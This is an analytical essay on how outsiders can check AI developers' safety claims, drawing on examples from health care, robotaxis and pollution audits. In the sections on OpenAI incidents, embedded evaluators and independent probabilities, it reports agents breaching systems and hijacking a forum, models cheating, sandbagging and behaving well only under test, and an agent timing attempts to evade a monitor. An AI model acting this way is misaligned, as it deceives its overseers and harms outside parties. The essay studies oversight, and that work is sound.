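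OpenAI both made the forecasts and counted the outcomes, so the study checks its tests more than its honesty. If the same grader labels the conversations before and after release, any kind of harm it misses will be left out of both counts, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI has also examined whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share, in place of private ones. There is good reason to doubt this, because the WildChat conversations are several years old and people are unlikely to share sensitive ones. Even if WildChat worked as a substitute, outsiders would still need OpenAI's data on real use to score their forecasts.

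### Counting crashes

Driverless cars are much easier to check, because crashes happen often and other people witness them. The robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo supplies the mileage and the crash reports and does the analysis. But it is legally required to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and the police, a hospital or an insurer usually has a record of a crash too. The human baseline comes largely from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo has to estimate how many. An error in that estimate could change the 82% noticeably, but it would have to be enormous to remove the difference. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working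 with Waymo, compared liability claims across 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. That study was not fully independent either, but the claims came from people who had a strong reason to report an injury.

Deaths are harder to compare. American drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles at that rate would produce about three. Chance alone could easily make the actual count one or six, so a fair comparison would need far more driving.

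### What OpenAI's agents did, and when anyone found out

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have also begun to cause events that outsiders can count. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company rated two of the latest four as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

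In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Outsiders found at least one incident that the developer had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). About two weeks later, OpenAI published six more incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and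 Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The timing suggests that the Reuters story added pressure, though OpenAI may already have been preparing the framework.

Other counts from the same weeks are much larger than 19. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These figures mean that 19 is a count of what OpenAI had investigated and chosen to publish, and probably a poor guide to how often its agents misbehave. They don't prove that OpenAI concealed anything, since one incident can affect many organisations and many of the episodes may turn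 out to be harmless.

The public evidence shows that OpenAI reported the incidents late, but not why. Either its monitoring was too weak to notice them sooner, or it noticed them and waited, which would be selective reporting. A legal deadline such as California's 15 days does little about weak monitoring, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system modelled on those for medicines and transport. Reports would be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser ones. They argue that a broad or vague duty would discourage people from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor reports. However, a narrow definition gives the developer more to gain from how each event is classified, much as the eight-minute target did for ambulance trusts.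 They would also let users and other companies report, which would help to catch events that the developer had played down.

### When a higher count is good news

A developer can lower its reported incident count without making its agents safer. It can rate a serious incident as minor, combine several into one or spend less on looking for them. An honest developer's count can also rise as its agents become safer, if its monitoring improves. Suppose its agents cause 100 incidents in one quarter and it detects 20% of them, so it reports 20. In the next quarter, safer agents cause 60 incidents and better monitoring catches 60% of them, so it reports 36, an 80% increase even though actual incidents fell by 40%.

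A second list of incidents would help to separate the two effects. Suppose organisations affected by a developer's agents independently find 20 incidents, five of which are already in the developer's log. If those 20 are typical, the log captures about a quarter of all incidents. Sanghavi and colleagues used hospital bills as their second list in the same way. For AI, the estimate would probably be too high, because incidents that outsiders notice are likely to be easy for the developer to notice too.

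Interpreting the count also requires the total number of agent tasks, because 19 incidents would be alarming in a million tasks but might be very few in ten billion. The developer also holds that total, and an outsider could compare two companies only if both counted tasks the same way.

### What zero events can prove

Suppose a developer watches 10,000 uses of a model and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have happened to occur. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

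(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

Dividing three by the number of uses gives a quick approximation. If people then use the model a billion times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures.

| Uses observed with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
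| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the observed uses resemble later ones and that the developer would recognise every failure. If the developer recognises only half of them, the upper bound roughly doubles. If the observed users are ordinary customers but later users include skilled attackers, the bound may not apply.

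It is impossible to verify a claim about rare catastrophes by waiting to see whether one happens. Suppose one company believes its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and another puts its model's chance at 0.01%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance under the first estimate and a 99.99% chance under the second, so it gives almost no reason to prefer either. Safeguards also make results harder to interpret. If a developer decides that a model is dangerous and adds protections, and no harm follows, the protections may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

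Near misses are more common and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so a count of injury crashes would have left these events out, even though they showed something about how the cars handle an unusual road.

A developer can also break a claim about a catastrophe into steps and predict how often each one will occur. Suppose it expects an agent to attempt a forbidden action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, its monitor to miss 1 in 100 attempts, and its access controls to fail to stop 1 in 100 of the missed attempts. Multiplied together, these rates give one serious breach in 100 million tasks, too rare to check directly. But a million tasks should produce about 100 attempts, enough to see whether the first prediction was roughly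 right, and the developer can test the monitor and the controls separately with staged attempts. If it publishes the three predictions before release, outsiders with access to the counts can later compare the predictions with the results.

Multiplying the three rates is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent that can tell when the monitor is likely to miss something might make its attempts at those moments. The monitor would miss far more than 1 in 100 of them, even if it had passed every staged test.

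## What can outsiders catch when they see the underlying data?

Third-party data access means letting outsiders examine the records, models or logs behind a reported result. For example, an outsider who could read an agent's logs might notice that its attempts cluster at the moments when the monitor is weakest. Health care has far more of such access than AI does, partly because Medicare keeps its own copy of what insurers report and can share it without their permission.

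### Diagnoses that no doctor treated

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of Medicare Advantage records that its reporters had examined under a research agreement with the federal government. The records left out patients' names but covered doctor visits, hospital stays and prescriptions, so the reporters could search for diagnoses that insurers had added but no doctor had treated. They estimated that Medicare paid insurers about $50 billion for such diagnoses in the three years to 2021.

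Some of the diagnoses were close to impossible. More than 66,000 members had a diagnosis of diabetic cataracts after cataract surgery, which replaces the clouded lens with an artificial one. About 18,000 had an HIV diagnosis added by their insurer but received no treatment for it from a doctor.

UnitedHealth called the analysis inaccurate and biased, and insurers generally defend chart reviews and home visits as ways to find illness that doctors missed. Missed illness could explain untreated early kidney disease. It is a poor explanation for untreated HIV, which doctors normally treat as soon as they find it, and it can't explain a cataract diagnosed in an artificial lens. The reporters had billing records but not medical charts, so they could show that a diagnosis was probably wrong but not whether anyone at the insurer knew.

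Data like these can also produce false alarms. The economists Hanming Fang and Qing Gong (2017) used public Medicare files to estimate how many hours doctors would have needed for the services they billed. They flagged about 2,300 doctors for "potential" overbilling because their bills implied more than 100 hours of work a week. In 2020, Brett Matsumoto published a correction in the same journal showing that the files can overstate how many services a doctor performed because of how some services are billed. With more detailed claims data, many of the flags disappeared.

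An evaluator with a developer's logs would face the same problem. Suppose a developer has discarded 10,000 test runs, 100 of them for bad reasons. A screening method flags 90 of those 100, but also 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 runs. Only about 15% of the flagged runs were discarded for bad reasons, so the evaluator has to ask the engineers about each flagged run before accusing anybody.

### What each kind of access can expose

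Outsiders can have anything from an ordinary user account to a desk in the developer's office. Each further kind of access exposes ways of gaming that the earlier ones miss:

| Access | What an outsider can do | Gaming this can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Rerun published tests, reword the questions | Training on test-like material; release of a different version | Discarded runs; abilities behind safeguards |
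| Model with visible reasoning | See how it reached an answer and whether it suspected a test | Weak elicitation; good behaviour only under test | How the developer ran and graded its own tests |
| Internal checkpoints and logs | Count runs, regrade answers, compare versions | Publishing the best run; lenient grading; unpublished results | Runs that nobody logged; the reasons for a choice |
| Staff and documents | Ask who decided what, and when; read drafts | Choosing favourable tests; moving a threshold after seeing a result | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

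If an outsider with only the public model fails to reproduce a developer's score, the score may still be correct. Performance also depends on what OpenAI calls the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. Two honest testers with different harnesses can get quite different results, so the developer has to describe its harness in detail before anyone can check its score.

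Scores alone can't show whether a model did badly because it couldn't do the task or because it was holding back. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, helps answer that question. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, although those answers were the company's own word.

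A model's reasoning is less useful to outsiders when the model writes it with an audience in mind. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models. But the model also remarked far more often that it might be in a test, and once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the good result. Outsiders may also have little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see its reasoning on two of those days.

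The next step is access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and to the logs of its training and use. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) bases its case for this access on an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

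For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with unpublished information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. Someone with only the public models could not have assessed this, because it depended on which models the companies ran internally and how closely they monitored them.

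Staff and internal documents are the best evidence of why a result came out as it did. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR also used unpublished material to compare the public and private versions of the August 2026 risk report, and found that the public version left out doubt that the private one included. An email asking for one more run "because the last one failed" would be better evidence of motive than any number of regraded transcripts.

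### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator's access affects how much confidence a reader should have in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, describes four AI Assurance Levels that rate how much an audit can establish, so a high level doesn't necessarily mean the company is safe.

- At level 1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system. The report recommends this as a starting point for all developers of advanced models.
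- At level 2, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The report calls this a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At level 3, auditors take still less for granted and cover a wider range of the company's systems and internal processes.
- At level 4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

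Even an evaluator working inside the company would be well short of level 4. Employees can show outsiders a real log and withhold a second one that the outsiders don't know to ask for. The report asks companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials of the methods needed for levels 3 and 4.

The scale is useful for judging the experiments of 2026, when outsiders began working inside the companies. Evaluators who work this way, with access to internal systems and staff, are called embedded evaluators.

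### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

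After seeing Anthropic's compute figures, METR was confident that the company's use of more computing power for training did not explain why its models were improving faster. Without those figures, outsiders could only have guessed. METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration was due to AI doing research, and guessed about 80%.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. After Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

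METR says much of the hidden evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its judgement on a difficult question, and they can check only part of the material. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic chose its redactions to hide bad news, and the published conclusion was unflattering. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, but a developer trying to hide bad news could give the same reason.

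Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team deeper, "employee-like access". It also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that six METR staff can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, whereas it could have blocked METR's review of its August section on misalignment. METR has not yet published an assessment based entirely on the new terms, so it is too early to tell how much difference they make.

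### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. Two months later, the company named its first four. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are public in some detail, and differ from METR's at Anthropic:

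| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
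| Further limit on publishing | Some redactions too sensitive to describe fully | Statements by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

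In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see the models' full reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and they can run some of their own tests. This access could expose lenient grading, a poor choice of tests or a type of bad behaviour that the tests don't cover. It is less likely to expose results that OpenAI never published, because OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce reviews and decides on any request for more.

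The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most troubling of Transluce's terms. If the team finds that an unreleased model deceives its developers, the public report can't include that finding. The full version will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would learn of the deception. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee.

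Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Its six evaluators can speak freely with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way, according to Apollo's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

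Such a rule has some justification, since an employee may misremember or know only part of a story. But often only staff can explain why a result disappeared, and an engineer with something awkward to say will probably not want the company told first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might find the informal discussion behind a decision. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

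METR's own work at OpenAI may examine one topic in more depth. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will study bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the answers or actions the developer wants. METR will set its own priorities within that run, test checkpoints from it and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to a public check.

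### Apollo's complaint

Apollo's pilot ran into trouble within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Apollo had already considered the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought that such narrow access might prevent a definite result. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026)).

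The published descriptions are consistent with both sides' positions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards a model for undermining its developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Examining one part of one model's training could help answer the first question but would reveal almost nothing about internal use. However, OpenAI's description divided the work into two stages and promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first, so OpenAI may sincerely believe that both sides agreed to a narrow first stage.

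If Meinke is right, a developer that decides which run an outsider examines can offer its cleanest one, just as a developer that reports one test run can pick the best. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", so its final reports should at least make the scope clear.

### Reasons for holding material back

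Developers have three main reasons for limiting what outsiders see or publish. The first is security. Attackers could use details of how a model can help with a weapon or how its safeguards work, and each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak. The second is trade secrets. Anthropic cites its compute and training information as an example of commercially sensitive material. The third is users' privacy, because the most realistic evidence of a model's behaviour often comes from private conversations.

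These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to withhold material from a vetted evaluator. Medicare's records are at least as private as a chatbot's, and researchers have used them for decades. They sign agreements limiting how they use the data, many work inside a secure government system, and they may not publish a count of fewer than 11 patients. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar arrangements for AI, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records too sensitive to share directly, though somebody would then have to check that system.

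Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them could train on them, even by accident, and make later results less informative. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting both sides' privacy and explores using cryptography and secure hardware to do so.

Evaluators usually respond to redaction by insisting on the right to state what they had to leave out. This works well for a single missing fact. If METR writes that a conclusion rests on compute figures it can't publish, readers know where the gap is. It works less well when most of the important evidence is missing, as in METR's report on Anthropic.

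Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. If evaluators published only a verdict, readers couldn't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and a company could more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Other developers and outside scientists could also learn from the evidence. Cotra concedes that there are limits to what evaluators can publish. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

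Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet, because developers' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. That objection is fair for much of what is in risk reports, but it applies less to a specific number, such as a score on 600 prompts, which an evaluator with the transcripts can already check.

### A legal right to the data

In all of these arrangements, the developer agreed to give the evaluator access. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act makes access compulsory for a different kind of company. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give approved researchers access to unpublished data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or how well the company reduces them.

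A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and explain how the data will stay secure. The regulator in the country where the company has its European base then decides whether to grant access. The company has 15 days to object, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company itself decides whether to grant Transluce's requests.

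The right to unpublished data took effect only in October 2025, so researchers have little experience with it. The same article separately covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Article 40 applies to an AI developer only if it runs a service that the Commission has designated as very large. Even then, researchers could more easily justify a request for data about harm to users than one for the test logs of an unreleased model. The company also extracts the data itself, so researchers may have no way of knowing whether they received all of it.

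### Is the tested model the one in use?

An auditor could inspect every log behind a test and still be wrong about the product if the developer later releases a different model. The simplest safeguard is a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) that changes if even one parameter changes. An auditor can record the tested model's fingerprint, but outside users see only answers, so someone has to prove that those answers come from a model with the same fingerprint.

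A developer can publish a model's fingerprint and then attach to an answer a cryptographic proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it from a given input. The proof doesn't reveal the model's parameters, which protects trade secrets, and users don't have to trust the developer's hardware or staff. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. A developer could more realistically prove a random sample of answers, provided that it didn't know when producing the answers which ones outsiders would ask about.

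Secure hardware is faster. Some chips can run software in a sealed area, measure what they have loaded and sign the measurement with the manufacturer's built-in key. This is called attestation. A user who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to learn which model is running on that machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the safety test itself in such an area, so that the developer never sees the auditor's questions and the auditor never sees the model. The signed result links the score to a fingerprint of the tested model, so users can later check that they are talking to the same one.

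Attestation is vulnerable because developers or their cloud suppliers own the machines. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from secure areas on Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which the operator always has but an outside hacker rarely does. Attestation therefore protects better against an accidental mismatch or a few dishonest employees than against a company determined to cheat.

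Both methods prove only that the parameters match. A developer could test a model with its safeguards on and sell it with some of them off, unless the fingerprint also covers the surrounding software and instructions. The parameters would also match if the developer had tested the model with only one plain prompt and no tools. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test would have the same fingerprint in testing and in deployment.

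## Who should choose and pay the checker, and what should a bad finding cost?

The best evidence on how to pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where doubling inspections at randomly chosen factories barely improved compliance. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an independent environmental audit each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution over three visits and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

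Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 of these plants. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year.
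- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Plants under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of them.

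### Readings just under the limit

The clearest results are for particulates, or fine dust, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. When engineers measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the engineers would have found the same cluster just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were fabricating data, which is much closer to plain falsehood than most of the hospital evidence.

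Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new rules placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with the 14% the engineers found there.

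Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because they faced the harshest penalties. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

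The experiment can't show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that paying auditors from a central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient one, and that random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work.

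### Who picks the evaluators of AI developers?

AI developers choose their own evaluators under all of the main current arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Not the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models free | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
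| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no payment | OpenAI, by not renewing a pilot |
| White House accord | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer, which must then hire another auditor |

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment, but a developer can still deny it access to the next model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model capabilities, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developer. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. For closed models, METR depends heavily on developers' goodwill. Its unflattering findings about Anthropic's speed-up suggest that this dependence hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't know what a more independent evaluator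 would have written.

The Illinois law's limits on fees and financial interests deal with only part of the problem, because an auditor paid a fixed fee may still be lenient in order to be hired again the next year. Gujarat barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. Auditors misreported anyway, because a reputation for leniency brought in more work.

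This worry may be greater in AI, where a few developers would be the only large clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

The White House accord puts even fewer restrictions on the auditors that companies hire. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then certify them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

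None of these AI arrangements appears to include the random re-checks that Gujarat used. A second team could regrade a sample of an evaluator's transcripts or rerun some of its tests, as the engineers repeated the auditors' readings. Re-checking a judgement, such as whether a speed-up has reached a factor of two, would be harder because two competent teams could reasonably disagree.

### Five other ways to organise the checking

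A compliance review is the easiest option to start with. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent party check whether a developer follows its own framework. The case for it is that outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing, and that expecting a review gives a company a reason to follow its rules more carefully. The paper acknowledges that reviews could create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation, and suggests borrowing solutions from other industries. A more serious objection, as with the Illinois audits, is that a favourable review offers little assurance if the framework is weak. The company may also have picked a lenient reviewer.

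A regulator could instead copy Gujarat by charging every developer a levy and assigning evaluators from a central pool. This option has the strongest evidence behind it, but finding enough qualified people with no ties to the companies would be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can assess the most capable models. The field is so small that, among contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, a third works for the California office that receives developers' reports, and a fourth works at Transluce, which OpenAI chose as an evaluator. These ties don't imply bias, but random assignment among so few people wouldn't guarantee independence. The regulator would also need to match evaluators to subjects, since a biology laboratory may know nothing about cyberattacks.

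Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a third option, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US stockbrokers fund through membership fees. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could pay specialists well and apply the same tests to everyone, and no single developer could dismiss it. The main objection is that the industry would fund and help run its own supervisor. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers to join and has a government agency supervise FINRA. A voluntary AI body would lose that power whenever an important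 member left.

Elon Musk has proposed that AI developers, including three or four leading Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills and the incentive to look hard for faults. But a competitor might exaggerate them or learn trade secrets, and companies that expect to test each other again could agree to be lenient. President Trump seemed to have a similar idea when he described the accord to reporters. He said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the accord's terms rely on hired auditors.

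Government testers would not depend on developers for income, and a legislature could give them the right to demand access, but they may depend on politicians. *AP sources* (PBS News, November 2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the US government's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but the administration has celebrated its agreement with six companies, so it has some interest in favourable findings about them.

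The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. This requirement would stop a developer from dismissing evaluators at will, but it would resemble the Gujarat reform only if someone other than the developer also chose them.

Of these options, a standards body with compulsory membership, public oversight and random re-checks of its own evaluators looks the most promising. The developer would no longer choose its checker, and the government wouldn't have to hire scarce specialists at civil service pay. But even a fully independent checker can only report a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen said the missing pieces include ways to tell the right people about a failed check and a duty to fix the problems it found.

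### What enforcement achieved in health care

The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when someone overcharges it. A successful whistleblower usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, and the wrongdoer can owe three times the government's loss. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied Medicare spending after successful whistleblower suits and estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements had deterred about $18.9 billion in further spending. The estimate comes from large, successful cases, so an average suit probably achieves less. Still, the estimate fits the evidence on hospital audits, where most of the savings also came from bills that hospitals never sent.

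David Howard and Ian McCarthy (2021) examined a Justice Department investigation into implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. Medicare generally doesn't pay for one within 40 days of a heart attack or 90 days of bypass surgery, because the heart may recover without it. Hundreds of hospitals had implanted them too soon. Howard and McCarthy estimated that the investigation reduced implants by about 22%, and that unnecessary procedures accounted for only about half of the drop. The threat of punishment reduced unnecessary implants, but it may also have discouraged doctors from treating some patients who would have benefited.

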